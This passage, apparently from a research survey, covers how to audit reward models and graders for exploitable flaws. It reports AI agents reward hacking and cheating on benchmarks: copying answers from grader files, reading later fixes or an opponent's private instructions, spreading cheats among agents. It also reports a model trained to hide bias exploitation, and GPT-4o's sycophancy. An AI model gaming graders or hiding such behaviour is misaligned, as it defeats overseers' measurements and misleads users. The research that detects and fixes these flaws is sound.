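Other flaws have a single cause that affects many tasks at once. SWE-bench Verified takes its problems from the history of public software projects, and other users had reported that agents could read later changes in a project's stored history, including the real fix. CAISI searched its logs for this and found that Claude Opus 4 had looked at later changes in some runs but never at the official solution to its own task. Similarly, o3 used internet access to read newer versions of the code in two tasks. Removing the later history would fix the first flaw across the whole benchmark, and restricting internet access would fix the second.

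Audits that compare two graders can mistake bugs for cheating. EleutherAI gives each of its 26 types of exploit a deliberately weak verifier and checks the same programs with a secure one. A program that passes the weak verifier but fails the secure one looks like a hack. But many of the apparent hacks in an early version of the data were honest programs with bugs that the weak verifier didn't test for. These programs reveal gaps in the weak verifier but are poor evidence that the model meant to cheat.

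### Whether a learned exploit carries over

If a model learns to exploit one flawed task and then cheats on others, repairing that task after training will not stop the cheating on the others. EleutherAI tested whether cheating spreads this way. It trained existing models further on 371 examples of 13 types of exploit, then tested them on 13 types that had not appeared in that training.

Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B were about equally able to find new exploits, each succeeding with about 35 percent of them when the prompt told them to look. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS 20B still used exploits in about 25 percent of cases, while Qwen did so in less than 5 percent. Fine-tuning mostly made models more reliable at exploits they could already find on request. The experiment covers only programming problems, so it cannot show whether models would do the same in other kinds of work.

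To study wider transfer, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. The training data always included mathematics and programming, and for some models it also included a broader range of tasks. The average cheating rate rose in all four pairs, with relative increases of 32 to 170 percent. The average increase was 301 percent in the suite's programming and data-entry settings and 43 percent in the others.

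This suggests that cheating carries over most strongly to tasks that resemble the training. The researchers could not inspect the training runs, so the result doesn't show that the training graders were flawed. Ordinary reasoning practice may have had the same effect. Some of the earlier models also struggled to make progress in the more complicated settings, so cheating may have increased partly because later models were newly able to cheat, rather than more inclined to.

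Cheating can also spread between tasks without any training. In Vaid (2026), *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, some agents saw a cheat that had passed the automated check in a shared record of their teammates' work, while others saw an empty record. All of them then received a new problem with an empty record. Of the agents that had seen the accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated on the new problem, compared with 32 percent of the others. A single exploitable task can therefore raise the cheating rate on other tasks when the same agents work on both. An evaluator who starts every task with a fresh agent will miss this effect.

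## How to search for errors in rare states

Random checks rarely find an error like the one-flaw grader's, which affects 1 output in 10,000. If a person carefully checks 300 outputs drawn at random, the probability that none of them contains the error is 0.9999^300, or about 97 percent, so the audit has about a 3 percent chance of finding it.

### What random sampling can rule out

In general, *n* independent samples all miss an error of frequency *p* with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a 95 percent chance of at least one hit, this has to fall to 0.05. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, which gives

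*n* ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *p*

An error on 1 output in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 samples. At two minutes per check, that is 1,000 hours of work.

The same formula gives the *rule of three*: if *n* samples contain no errors, we can be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. After 300 error-free samples, the rate could still be almost 1 percent. After 30,000, there could still be a faulty output with a probability of about 0.01 percent. In the earlier calculation with β = 1, such an output could make up about half of the policy's samples if its proxy reward was 9.2 points above the rest.

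The rule assumes the checker recognizes every error. If the checker catches only half, the limit doubles to 6 ÷ *n*. The rule also covers only the distribution the samples came from. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 language models multi-step jobs, such as building a data pipeline or tracing a fault through server logs, and recorded shortcuts such as copying answers from the grader's files. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 took no shortcuts on the standard tasks, which put their rates below about 1.3 percent. On harder versions with the same shortcuts available, their rates were 1.8 and 1.2 percent. Either increase could be chance, but all 13 models cheated more often on the harder versions.

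To reduce the amount of careful checking, an auditor can have the grader score 30,000 outputs and then check only the 300 with the highest scores. This works well for the one-flaw grader, because the bad output scores higher than everything else. It helps much less with a pass/fail verifier, because a hack gets the same score as every correct answer.

### Letting an optimizer search

An auditor can also train a policy against the grader and read what it produces. Training makes overrated outputs more common, so a rare exploit may become frequent enough to notice. OpenAI found the lagoon exploit in CoastRunners this way, though by accident. The method only works if the policy can reach the error during training. It also tends to reveal one exploit at a time, because a policy that has settled on one produces little else.

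Plain optimization can also be a weak way to search for errors. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained policies on reward models for three times as many steps as gave the best results. Only about a fifth of these attacks succeeded, meaning that the reward model preferred the policy's reply to an alternative that human judges thought was better. In a related test, many of the over-optimized replies were still good apart from quirks such as excessive formatting.

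Their own method, Adv-RM, trains an adversary to find replies on which two reward models disagree. If R₁ is the score from the reward model under attack and R₂ the score from another one, the adversary earns

- R₁ − λR₂ if R₁ is above the average for ordinary replies to the prompt
- R₁ − C otherwise, where C is a constant that makes this case always pay less

The researchers set λ between 8 and 12, so the adversary mostly looks for replies that the other model scores very low, as long as the target still scores them above average. In a synthetic test, this design succeeded 93 percent of the time under a strict definition of success. The rate fell to 16 percent when the two scores had equal weight, and to zero without the above-average requirement.

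| Reward model under attack | Plain optimization | Adv-RM | Replies that Adv-RM found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B | 20% | 100% | Repeat the prompt |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 24% | 83% | Have gibberish in the middle of a long text |
| Nemotron 340B | 18% | 79% | Have no punctuation |

These success rates come from human judges and about 50 examples per method. Each reward model had a different flaw, and attacks on one Nemotron model did not work on the other. The errors look concentrated because a normal chatbot almost never writes replies like these, but the search targets unusual replies, so it cannot show whether most of a reward model's error lies in them.

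Bukharin and colleagues then added about 1,000 of the adversary's replies to the training data as rejected examples, trained a new reward model from scratch and attacked it again. After two rounds the attack stopped working. Policies trained on the new reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps. The reward model's score on a standard benchmark of comparisons barely changed, from 83.3 to 84.0 percent. We would expect this pattern if the repair removed a few rare errors and left ordinary judgments unchanged. The whole procedure took about three times as much computing as ordinary training.

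The main weakness of this search is that it misses errors both reward models share. If both overrate long replies, for example, they won't disagree about them, and the adversary will get no reward for length. Disagreement was also a useful sign of low quality only in extreme cases. Its correlation with quality was −0.70 among the adversary's replies but −0.05 among ordinary ones.

Someone still has to recognize the exploits. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) automates this by training two systems together, one to search a fixed reward model for exploits and the other to spot exploitative replies from the reward model's internal activity. Later training then reduces the reward for suspicious replies. A detector trained in one domain helped suppress exploits in others. Exploitative behavior also carried over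 between domains, since a policy that learned to game code graders became more sycophantic even though sycophancy wasn't rewarded.

### Forecasting failures that a sample did not contain

A small sample can provide information about rare failures even if it contains none. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure how likely a particular prompt is to produce a particular behavior. They study harmful outputs, such as instructions for making dangerous substances, but an auditor could apply the same method to any exploit that can be described in advance. When the behavior is one exact output, the auditor can calculate its probability directly from the model's token probabilities, even if that probability is one in a million.

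The forecast uses only the prompts with the highest probabilities. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the top 1 percent have a probability of at least 10^−6 and the top 0.1 percent at least 10^−4. Going ten times further into the tail has cut the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. The method assumes that each further factor of ten cuts it by the same fraction:

| Share of prompts | Probability of the behavior is at least |
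|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | 0.0001% |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 1.7% |

The researchers plot −log(−log *p*) against the logarithm of the number of prompts and fit a straight line to the ten highest values. The justification comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in big samples.

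Jones and colleagues used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability that any one of as many as 90,000 prompts would produce a given behavior. For harmful outputs, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, although the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. The forecast was too low in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the prompts. Even if each of 100,000 prompts has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing the behavior, the chance of seeing it at least once is 63 percent.

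The method assumes that later prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts and that the model stays the same. Training on a flawed grader breaks the second assumption, so a forecast made before training can help estimate whether an exploit will appear early enough for training to reinforce it, but not how common it will become. The forecast will also miss a loophole in a single odd task if nothing like it appears among the ten highest values. Optimization has different weaknesses. Jones and colleagues point out that it can find failures too rare to matter in practice and miss common ones by searching over the wrong kind of input.

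### Planting flaws to test the audit

An auditor who finds no flaws needs to know how likely the search was to find them. One way to measure this is to plant known flaws and count how many the search finds. Suppose the auditor plants ten flaws and the search finds eight of them, along with four real ones. If real flaws are as easy to find as planted ones, the hit rate is about 80 percent and there are probably five real flaws, one of them still undiscovered. Ten planted flaws give only a rough estimate. The true hit rate could be anywhere from 44 to 97 percent, so the four discoveries are compatible with a total of up to nine real flaws.

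*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that could be adapted for this purpose. Like the Terminal Bench version described earlier, it has planted flaws and a program that records every use of them. Language models played a set of text games with access to a simulated file system containing four kinds of flaw. The table shows how often the models used each kind in runs of three games.

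| Planted flaw | Average over 12 models | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bug in the game's code | 34.8% | 8% | 50% |
| A file with the opponent's private instructions | 17.5% | 0% | 60% |
| A file with the solution | 12.7% | 0% | 56% |
| A file that inserts text into the opponent's prompt | 3.8% | 0% | 31% |

These figures combine finding a flaw with choosing to use it, because the prompts asked the models only to win. An auditor who wanted to measure search alone would have to tell the model to look for exploits. Still, the results varied enough between models that relying on one searcher is risky. GPT-5.4 never opened the solution file but used the bug in 28 percent of runs, while Gemini 3.1 Pro used the bug in 8 percent and read the opponent's instructions in 34 percent.

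The hit rate also depends on how well the flaws are hidden. Roth and colleagues hid the solution to a Wordle word game at six levels of difficulty, from a file whose location was given in the prompt to an encrypted file among decoys. Two models used the solution every time at the easiest level and never at the other five. An auditor who planted only obvious flaws would therefore have measured a perfect hit rate for both models.

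Short, easy tests can miss flaws as well. Models often played several games of Wordle before they first used the solution file, and then almost always used it again. Most models cheated more as the games got harder, for example when Wordle allowed two guesses instead of six. The design assumes that the original game has no flaws, since the program records only the planted ones.

### Recognizing a hack in a transcript

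A search may produce thousands of transcripts, too many for people to read. *RH-Detect* tests whether inexpensive language models can sort them. Each detector reads a transcript and estimates the probability that it shows reward hacking. The main test uses 5,021 transcripts, about half of which contain hacks, from six of the paper's eleven data sets. The six are School of Reward Hacks, a set of realistic hacks published under the name Jozdien, TRACE, METR's MALT, Countdown-Code and a set of computing problems with exposed answers.

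AUC here measures how well a detector ranks hacks above clean transcripts. The last two columns compare accuracy on MALT and TRACE, where agents use tools over many steps, with accuracy on the other four sources.

| Detector | AUC | Clean transcripts flagged | Accuracy on MALT and TRACE | Accuracy on the other sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 0.962 | 3.5% | 80.2% | 96.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.960 | 2.2% | 82.5% | 95.9% |
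| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.936 | 6.4% | 81.2% | 91.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.890 | 6.2% | 76.2% | 88.3% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.817 | 35.3% | 83.0% | 73.6% |

A sixth detector, Grok 4.1 Fast, had an AUC of 0.960 but became unavailable before the researchers could test it on MALT.

These results look less impressive when hacks are rare. If 1 output in 10,000 is a hack, a detector that flags 2.2 percent of clean transcripts will raise about 220 false alarms for each real hack. A person could still read about 220 transcripts instead of 10,000. Missed hacks are a bigger problem for the audit. The four stronger detectors in the table had detection rates about 25 to 28 percentage points lower in MALT and TRACE than elsewhere. Tool use may not explain the gap, since the sources also differ in length, labeling and type of hack. The test also left out 153 transcripts, all from MALT, because they were too long.

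Training a detector on known hacks did not reliably help with unfamiliar ones. The researchers held out each of the six sources in turn, trained a small Qwen model on the other five, and tested it on the held-out source. Average AUC rose from 0.859 to 0.895, but on School of Reward Hacks it fell from 0.869 to 0.729. Because such detectors look for signs of cheating, they may also miss honest but buggy programs that a verifier wrongly accepts.

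### Patching and testing again

Once an auditor has found some exploits, repairing them and testing again gives evidence about how many remain. If errors are concentrated, a few repairs should lower the hacking rate and keep it low. If every repair leads to a new exploit, the errors extend beyond the loopholes found so far.

Thaman tested four general repairs, separately and together. In the baseline environment, as is common practice, the agent could read the test scripts and related files.

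| Repair | Runs with an exploit |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Vary file names or embed a unique code in each run | 5.2% |
| Check that each step was really done | 4.4% |
| Remove files the task does not need | 4.1% |
| Run the grader outside the agent's reach, with strict checks | 3.8% |
| All four | 0.8% |

No single repair removed even half of the exploits, so they did not all come from one loophole. But four general changes removed 88 percent of them across all the tasks, while the success rate fell only from 83.2 to 82.8 percent. In one baseline run, o3 had to find records in a 50-megabyte log but instead copied them from a file of precomputed answers. Without that file, it solved the task legitimately.

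The drop from 6.5 to 0.8 percent is large, but the remaining rate is uncertain. Thaman used automatic rules to count exploits, and a manual check of 50 unflagged runs found no missed exploits. By the rule of three, as many as 6 percent of unflagged runs could still be exploits. No one trained the models in the repaired environment either, and doing so might have led to new exploits. Thaman expects hardening to bring diminishing returns as models improve unless the tests keep changing too.

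Attacks that adapt to repairs can find errors that a fixed set of attacks misses. In the KernelBench experiment by Zhong and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash both attacked and repaired the shared grader over 14 rounds. The researchers also tested the grader against a fixed set of attack programs written by Gemini 3.1 Pro. Without repairs, 76 percent of the unaided attacks in this set succeeded, but from round 8 onward none did. Gemini 3 Flash, which could read the grader's code, was still finding new exploits when the run ended, so the repairs had stopped the fixed attacks without removing every exploit.

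Rejecting every program also produces a hacking rate of zero. The final repairs in that experiment blocked all the attacks and all the legitimate programs, because they disabled a standard way of loading custom code. The system missed this because the reference solution it used to check each repair didn't load code that way. After the researchers had a model relax those repairs, 98 percent of Gemini's legitimate programs passed and the attacks still failed.

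Zeng and colleagues ran new attacks against the repaired verifiers, so their results are a better test of whether exploits run out. The table shows the share of Claude Opus 5's attacks that succeeded on the 102 Terminal Bench tasks.

| Stage | Without the verifier's code | With the verifier's code |
|---|---|---|
| Original verifiers | 69.9% | 99.3% |
| Grading moved to a separate sandbox | 30.1% | 96.1% |
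| After 2 rounds of repair | 18.3% | 76.8% |
| After 5 rounds | 13.1% | 72.9% |
| After 10 rounds | 12.7% | 67.0% |
| After 15 rounds | 12.1% | 63.1% |

For attackers without the code, the results fit the concentrated view fairly well. One general change removed more than half of the successful attacks, a few rounds of repair removed most of the rest, and the attack success rate stayed low. For attackers who can read the code, Claude still found an exploit in 72 percent of the tasks after 15 rounds of repair, so many of these verifiers clearly had more than one or two loopholes. However, the model that searched for exploits during the repairs was weaker than Claude, so repairs guided by a better search might have fixed some of the remaining flaws.

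Testing after each repair also worked better than collecting attacks in advance. When the system gathered up to 15 successful attacks per task and then made a single repair, Claude's attack success rate with the code was 83.3 percent, 20 percentage points higher than after repeated rounds of testing and repair. Some exploits appeared only after an earlier repair had blocked an easier one.

Across Terminal Bench and two other benchmarks, Claude could initially exploit 295 tasks without seeing the code. After the repairs, it failed all three attempts on 201 of them. That is a substantial improvement overall, but three failures are weak evidence that any one task is fixed, because an attack that works 63 percent of the time would fail three times in a row about 5 percent of the time.

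## How to measure errors that are spread thin and divide an audit

An auditor who knows which feature a grader overrates can measure the bias fairly easily with counterfactual pairs like those described earlier, such as a reply with jargon and the same reply without it. The error on a pair is the difference in proxy reward minus the difference in true reward, as a careful person judges it. If that person thinks the two versions are equally good, the error is the difference between the grader's scores.

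The error varies from pair to pair. If it averages 0.5 points with a standard deviation of 2, the number of pairs required is

*n* = ((1.96 + 0.84) × standard deviation ÷ bias)² = (2.8 × 2 ÷ 0.5)² ≈ 125

The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5 percent. The 0.84 gives the test 80 percent *power*, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting a bias that exists. Halving the bias quadruples the number of pairs needed, so a 1-point bias takes about 31 pairs, a quarter-point bias about 500 and a tenth-point bias about 3,100.

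Pairing removes most of the variation between questions. If the auditor instead compared unrelated replies with and without jargon, and their errors had a standard deviation of 4, the same test would take about 1,000 replies of each kind. Recording only which version of a pair scored higher also increases the sample needed. If errors are normally distributed and the versions are equally good, a half-point bias produces a 60–40 split, which takes about 200 pairs to detect.

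All these numbers are small compared with the 30,000 random samples needed to find an error on 1 output in 10,000, but they apply only once somebody has named the feature.

### A bias that OpenAI did not test for

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, validate their doubts and urge them toward impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

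The update did well on OpenAI's standard test sets, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was "slightly off", but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI went ahead because of the positive results from users. It finished the rollout on April 25 and began withdrawing the update three days later.

A larger user trial might not have helped. Such trials rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and side-by-side preferences, and OpenAI acknowledges that user feedback can favor agreeable replies. If the training reward and the trial both overrate agreement, adding users makes the trial's results more precise but doesn't remove the bias. Careful judges would have been more likely to detect the error by comparing replies that endorsed a user's bad plan with replies that did not. The case is consistent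 with a slight, widespread bias but cannot confirm one, because OpenAI did not publish the size of the reward error on individual replies.

### Finding the feature

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) automated the search for candidate features in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*. They gave a language model a set of replies with their scores and asked what the high-scoring ones had in common. Other models rewrote replies to add or remove each proposed feature. The search kept features that raised the reward model's score but that a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, disfavored, and then tried variations on them.

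One audit of Skywork-V2-8B searched 20 topics separately because a reward model may favor a feature only in certain contexts. This model, for example, favored lists in how-to guides but not across a broad mix of prompts. Seventeen candidate features reached the final test on new prompts, and ten held up. In a follow-up test, the reward model scored replies about 2.5 points higher when they included invented details about fictitious events, while the judge preferred those replies in only 16 percent of pairs.

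The oddest discovery was that the reward model scored answers about politics higher when they had triple spaces between words. It was found by luck. One sampled reply contained a typo, so the language model proposed spelling mistakes as a feature. Variations on that idea led to repeated words, which lowered the score, and then to extra spaces, which raised it. A human auditor would be unlikely to think of testing for triple spaces.

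Testing many candidates also requires a stricter threshold. If 20 features have no effect, testing each at the usual 5 percent threshold will produce at least one false alarm 64 percent of the time. The Bonferroni correction, which Wang and colleagues used to screen candidates, divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 20 features, each then needs about 240 pairs instead of 125, or 4,800 in total. Judging that many pairs is cheap with a language model but not with human raters.

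*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained small language models to propose features that explain why a reward model scored one of two replies to the same prompt higher. An explanation passes the test if adding the feature to the lower-scoring reply raises its score and removing it from the higher-scoring reply lowers that reply's score. Further training favors explanations that pass. On new pairs from three reward models, 38 to 48 percent of the trained models' explanations passed, compared with 35 to 38 percent for GPT-4o, which had no such training.

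However, a single pair is weak evidence about a slight bias. With an average effect of 0.5 points and a standard deviation of 2, an edit moves the score in the expected direction only 60 percent of the time. A real bias of this size would therefore pass both tests about 36 percent of the time, while an edit with random effects would pass 25 percent of the time. Edits can also change more than intended. In one example, adding a question about which type of wave the user meant raised a reply's score by 2.5 points, but the edit also removed an irrelevant question about the moon. Removing a similar request from a better reply lowered its score by only 0.3 points.

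The explanations are more useful for suggesting possible biases to test on a larger scale. From 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B, He et al. identified six: padding, polished wording, repeating the user's details, covering extra topics, sounding decisive, and giving precise-looking margins of uncertainty. They trained the reward model further on comparisons in which the rejected reply had one of these features. Accuracy on a benchmark of reward hacks rose from 70.2 to 78.7 percent, but the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2. The targeted data had a larger advantage on a second benchmark, raising accuracy from 69.0 to 74.5 percent, compared with 70.1 for ordinary data.

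Patterns in the training data can suggest candidates too, but a model may not have learned them. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had a language model write possible patterns as short programs that return true or false, such as one that checks whether a sentence contains "never". They kept the patterns that predicted the labels in two separate parts of the data. They then edited each pattern out of the text to see whether a trained model's prediction changed.

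Ravuru and Srivastava first applied this method to models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. Ten patterns passed the checks on the data, but nine affected the language model BERT and six affected RoBERTa. One pattern with a very strong link to the labels affected neither. In two sets of movie reviews, none of the 13 patterns they could test affected the model. On RewardBench2, a benchmark for reward models, they looked only for patterns in the data. Length and formatting were linked to rejected replies in one part of the benchmark, while none of 95 candidate patterns passed the checks in another. These results can suggest features to test, but they don't measure the error of any reward model. The method is also poorly suited to sycophancy, which is hard to express as a true-or-false program.

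Sometimes a person notices something odd. In OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), a safety researcher saw "goblins" and "gremlins" in replies from GPT-5.1 and asked colleagues to include the words in a check for verbal tics. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent. When the habit grew in a later model, OpenAI compared training outputs for the same task with and without these words. A reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality scored the outputs with these words higher in 76.2 percent of the data sets. A further search found the same habit with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

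OpenAI applied that reward only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality, which accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's replies and two-thirds of its mentions of goblins. But during training, creature words increased by nearly the same proportion without that prompt. An error in a reward applied only to some prompts can therefore affect behavior on others.

### Which biases a simple correction removes

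*One Bias After Another* tested whether one correction can remove a bias that an auditor has already named and measured. It used five reward models, including the leader on RewardBench2 at the time. For several features, the researchers compared replies with and without the feature to find its direction in the reward model's internal numbers, then removed that direction, much like the weight edit described earlier.

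| Bias | What the reward models did | Effect of removing a direction |
|---|---|---|
| Length | An older one rewarded padding, while several newer ones penalized it | Reduced the bias |
| Uncertainty | Preferred wrong answers stated plainly to wrong answers with a hedge | Reduced the bias in all five |
| Position | Accuracy varied by 2 to 28 percent with the position of the right answer | Reduced the bias in three |
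| Sycophancy | Agreed with a user's wrong answer 24 to 63 percent of the time | Reduced helpful agreement too, or had other costs |
| Model style | Scores rose or fell with how much a reply resembled a particular model's writing | The researchers expect it to resist |

The sycophancy test used only questions that the reward model answered correctly when the user offered no opinion. Sycophancy is hard to remove because users are often right, so the direction for agreeing with them also carries useful information. Style is a good example of a thinly spread error. Its correlation with the scores averaged about 0.1, though it reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some models' styles.

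Applying the first three corrections together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench2 only slightly, from 70.1 to 69.3 percent. But removing a bias doesn't necessarily improve the chosen answers much. When the reward models picked the best of 64 answers to school mathematics problems, the length correction reduced the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.076 to 0.007, but accuracy rose only from 62.1 to 62.8 percent.

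In *HARVE*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) removed several directions at once. They tested eight reward models on pairs of replies of similar length, one sound and one with a particular flaw, such as an invented authority or a missing caveat. For each reward model, they chose the three or four types of flaw it handled worst and computed a direction for each from the pairs it had ranked wrongly. They then edited the last layer's weights to reduce the influence of all those directions together.

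On the targeted flaws, the reward models chose the sound reply 21.1 percentage points more often on average (the detailed results imply 24). Retraining on data that included the same kinds of pairs produced a much smaller gain. On the other flaws, five reward models improved and three got worse, by up to 1.9 points. These errors were also not just a single preference for polished writing. In a separate test, removing a general style direction produced no average gain on the targeted flaws, while removing the full directions produced a gain of 16.7 points.

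HARVE improved all eight reward models on its sycophancy pairs, but the agreeable reply is always the worse one in those pairs, so the test could not detect a loss of agreement with users who are right. The result therefore may not contradict *One Bias After Another*, though it seems to. The edits may also go too far, because every reward model received a correction stronger than full removal, which reverses the old preference. For RM-Mistral, the edited weights penalize the targeted directions 1.5 times as strongly as the original weights rewarded them. Liu and colleagues did not train policies on the edited reward models, which could have shown whether this reversal leads to new problems.

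### Many small errors in separate places

Errors can also be numerous but confined to separate topics. A 2025 auditing game by Marks and colleagues is a useful model of this pattern. They trained a language model to exploit 52 supposed biases of reward models and to hide that it was doing so. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from the list, in which reward models supposedly favor chocolate in recipes, color words in Spanish replies, and atomic numbers wherever a reply mentions a chemical element. Marks and colleagues planted these biases in the language model as false beliefs, so they are not measured errors in a real reward model.

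Suppose a grader had 52 such biases, each affecting 1 prompt in 500 and changing the score by 1 point. About 10 percent of prompts would then have an error, and the worst 1 percent would carry about a tenth of the total error. The error would be neither clearly concentrated nor clearly spread thin. A random sample of 100 outputs would contain about ten errors, but few would have the same cause.

Counterfactual pairs work in this case only if the auditor chooses the right topic as well as the right feature. Averaged over all prompts, the chocolate bias is 0.002 points, which would take almost 8 million pairs to detect. On recipes alone, the bias is 1 point and takes about 31 pairs to detect.

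*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reports that three of the four human teams that investigated the original model uncovered its hidden objective. Kocher and colleagues later tried an automated method on the replication. They ran the model on ordinary text before and after its special training and listed the tokens whose scores had risen most. The list included "Kotlin", "chocolate" and "atomic", and its tokens related to at least a third of the 52 biases. When the text was Spanish or multilingual, the list also included color words.

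Such a token identifies a topic but not the bias itself. For example, an auditor couldn't tell from the token "JavaScript" alone that the bias concerned semicolons. The auditor could still use the list to decide which topics to test with counterfactual pairs.

### Dividing 1,000 judgments

An auditor usually doesn't know in advance which pattern a grader's errors follow. Suppose there is enough money for 1,000 careful human judgments, each covering either one output or one pair. The judges must be more reliable than the ratings that trained the grader, or they may share its biases, as the users in OpenAI's trial probably did. It makes sense to spend 600 judgments on a first round and hold back 400:

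- **200 on random outputs.** Two replies to each of 100 prompts let the auditor see whether an error affects the ranking or just shifts all scores for a prompt. If no reply has a serious error, the rule of three puts the rate below 1.5 percent, or 3 percent if replies to the same prompt tend to share errors.
- **250 on counterfactual pairs.** This is enough to test two features with 125 pairs each. A language model can first screen a longer list and pick the two most suspicious.
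- **150 on outputs of optimized policies.** Thirty high-scoring outputs from each of five training runs are better than 150 from one, because a policy that has found one exploit may produce little else.

The next table shows the results this first round would give for three invented graders: the one-flaw and half-point graders from earlier and the 52-bias grader above. The last column uses the earlier results for training with β = 1.

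| Grader | 200 random outputs | 250 pairs | 150 optimized outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-flaw | 2 percent chance of including the flaw | Nothing | About 141 have the flaw |
| Half-point | About 100 have the error, but it is easy to miss | 80 percent chance of detection if a tested feature causes it | About 93 have the error |
| 52-bias | About 21 have an error, with many different causes | Nothing, unless the topic and feature are right | Depends on the topics in the prompts |

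The auditor should use the results to allocate the other 400 judgments. If the optimized outputs contain an exploit that is missing from the random ones, most of these judgments should go to repairs. The auditor can patch the grader, train again and check 50 new outputs, repeating this up to eight times. If one or two patches stop the exploits, the grader probably had only a few that this kind of training can reach. If new exploits keep appearing after four patches, the remaining 200 judgments are better used on counterfactual pairs that test whatever the exploits have in common.

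If the random outputs contain many errors in the same direction, the reserve should go to counterfactual pairs instead. The auditor can look for features that the overrated replies share and test up to three of them. If a correction seems to work, the auditor should use one of the three tests to check a different feature on outputs from a newly trained policy. For example, the length penalty that Lamparth and colleagues tried made replies shorter but overconfident.

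Errors with many unrelated causes are the hardest to handle on this budget. Testing for a 1-point bias takes 31 pairs, so 400 judgments cover about 12 combinations of topic and feature. Testing all 52 would take about 1,600 judgments, more than the entire budget, even if the auditor already knew what to test. A language model would have to do most of the checking, and people would confirm the results on the topics that matter most.

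If the first round finds no errors, more random sampling is a poor use of the reserve. Even if another 400 random outputs were error-free, the upper limit on the error rate would fall only from 1.5 to 0.5 percent, and training can make a flaw dominant that starts in only 1 output in 10,000. Most of the 400 reserved judgments should go to outputs from longer training runs, different starting policies and searches for exploits. But if testers have a vague complaint, as they did about GPT-4o, 125 judgments are worth setting aside to test the most likely explanation.
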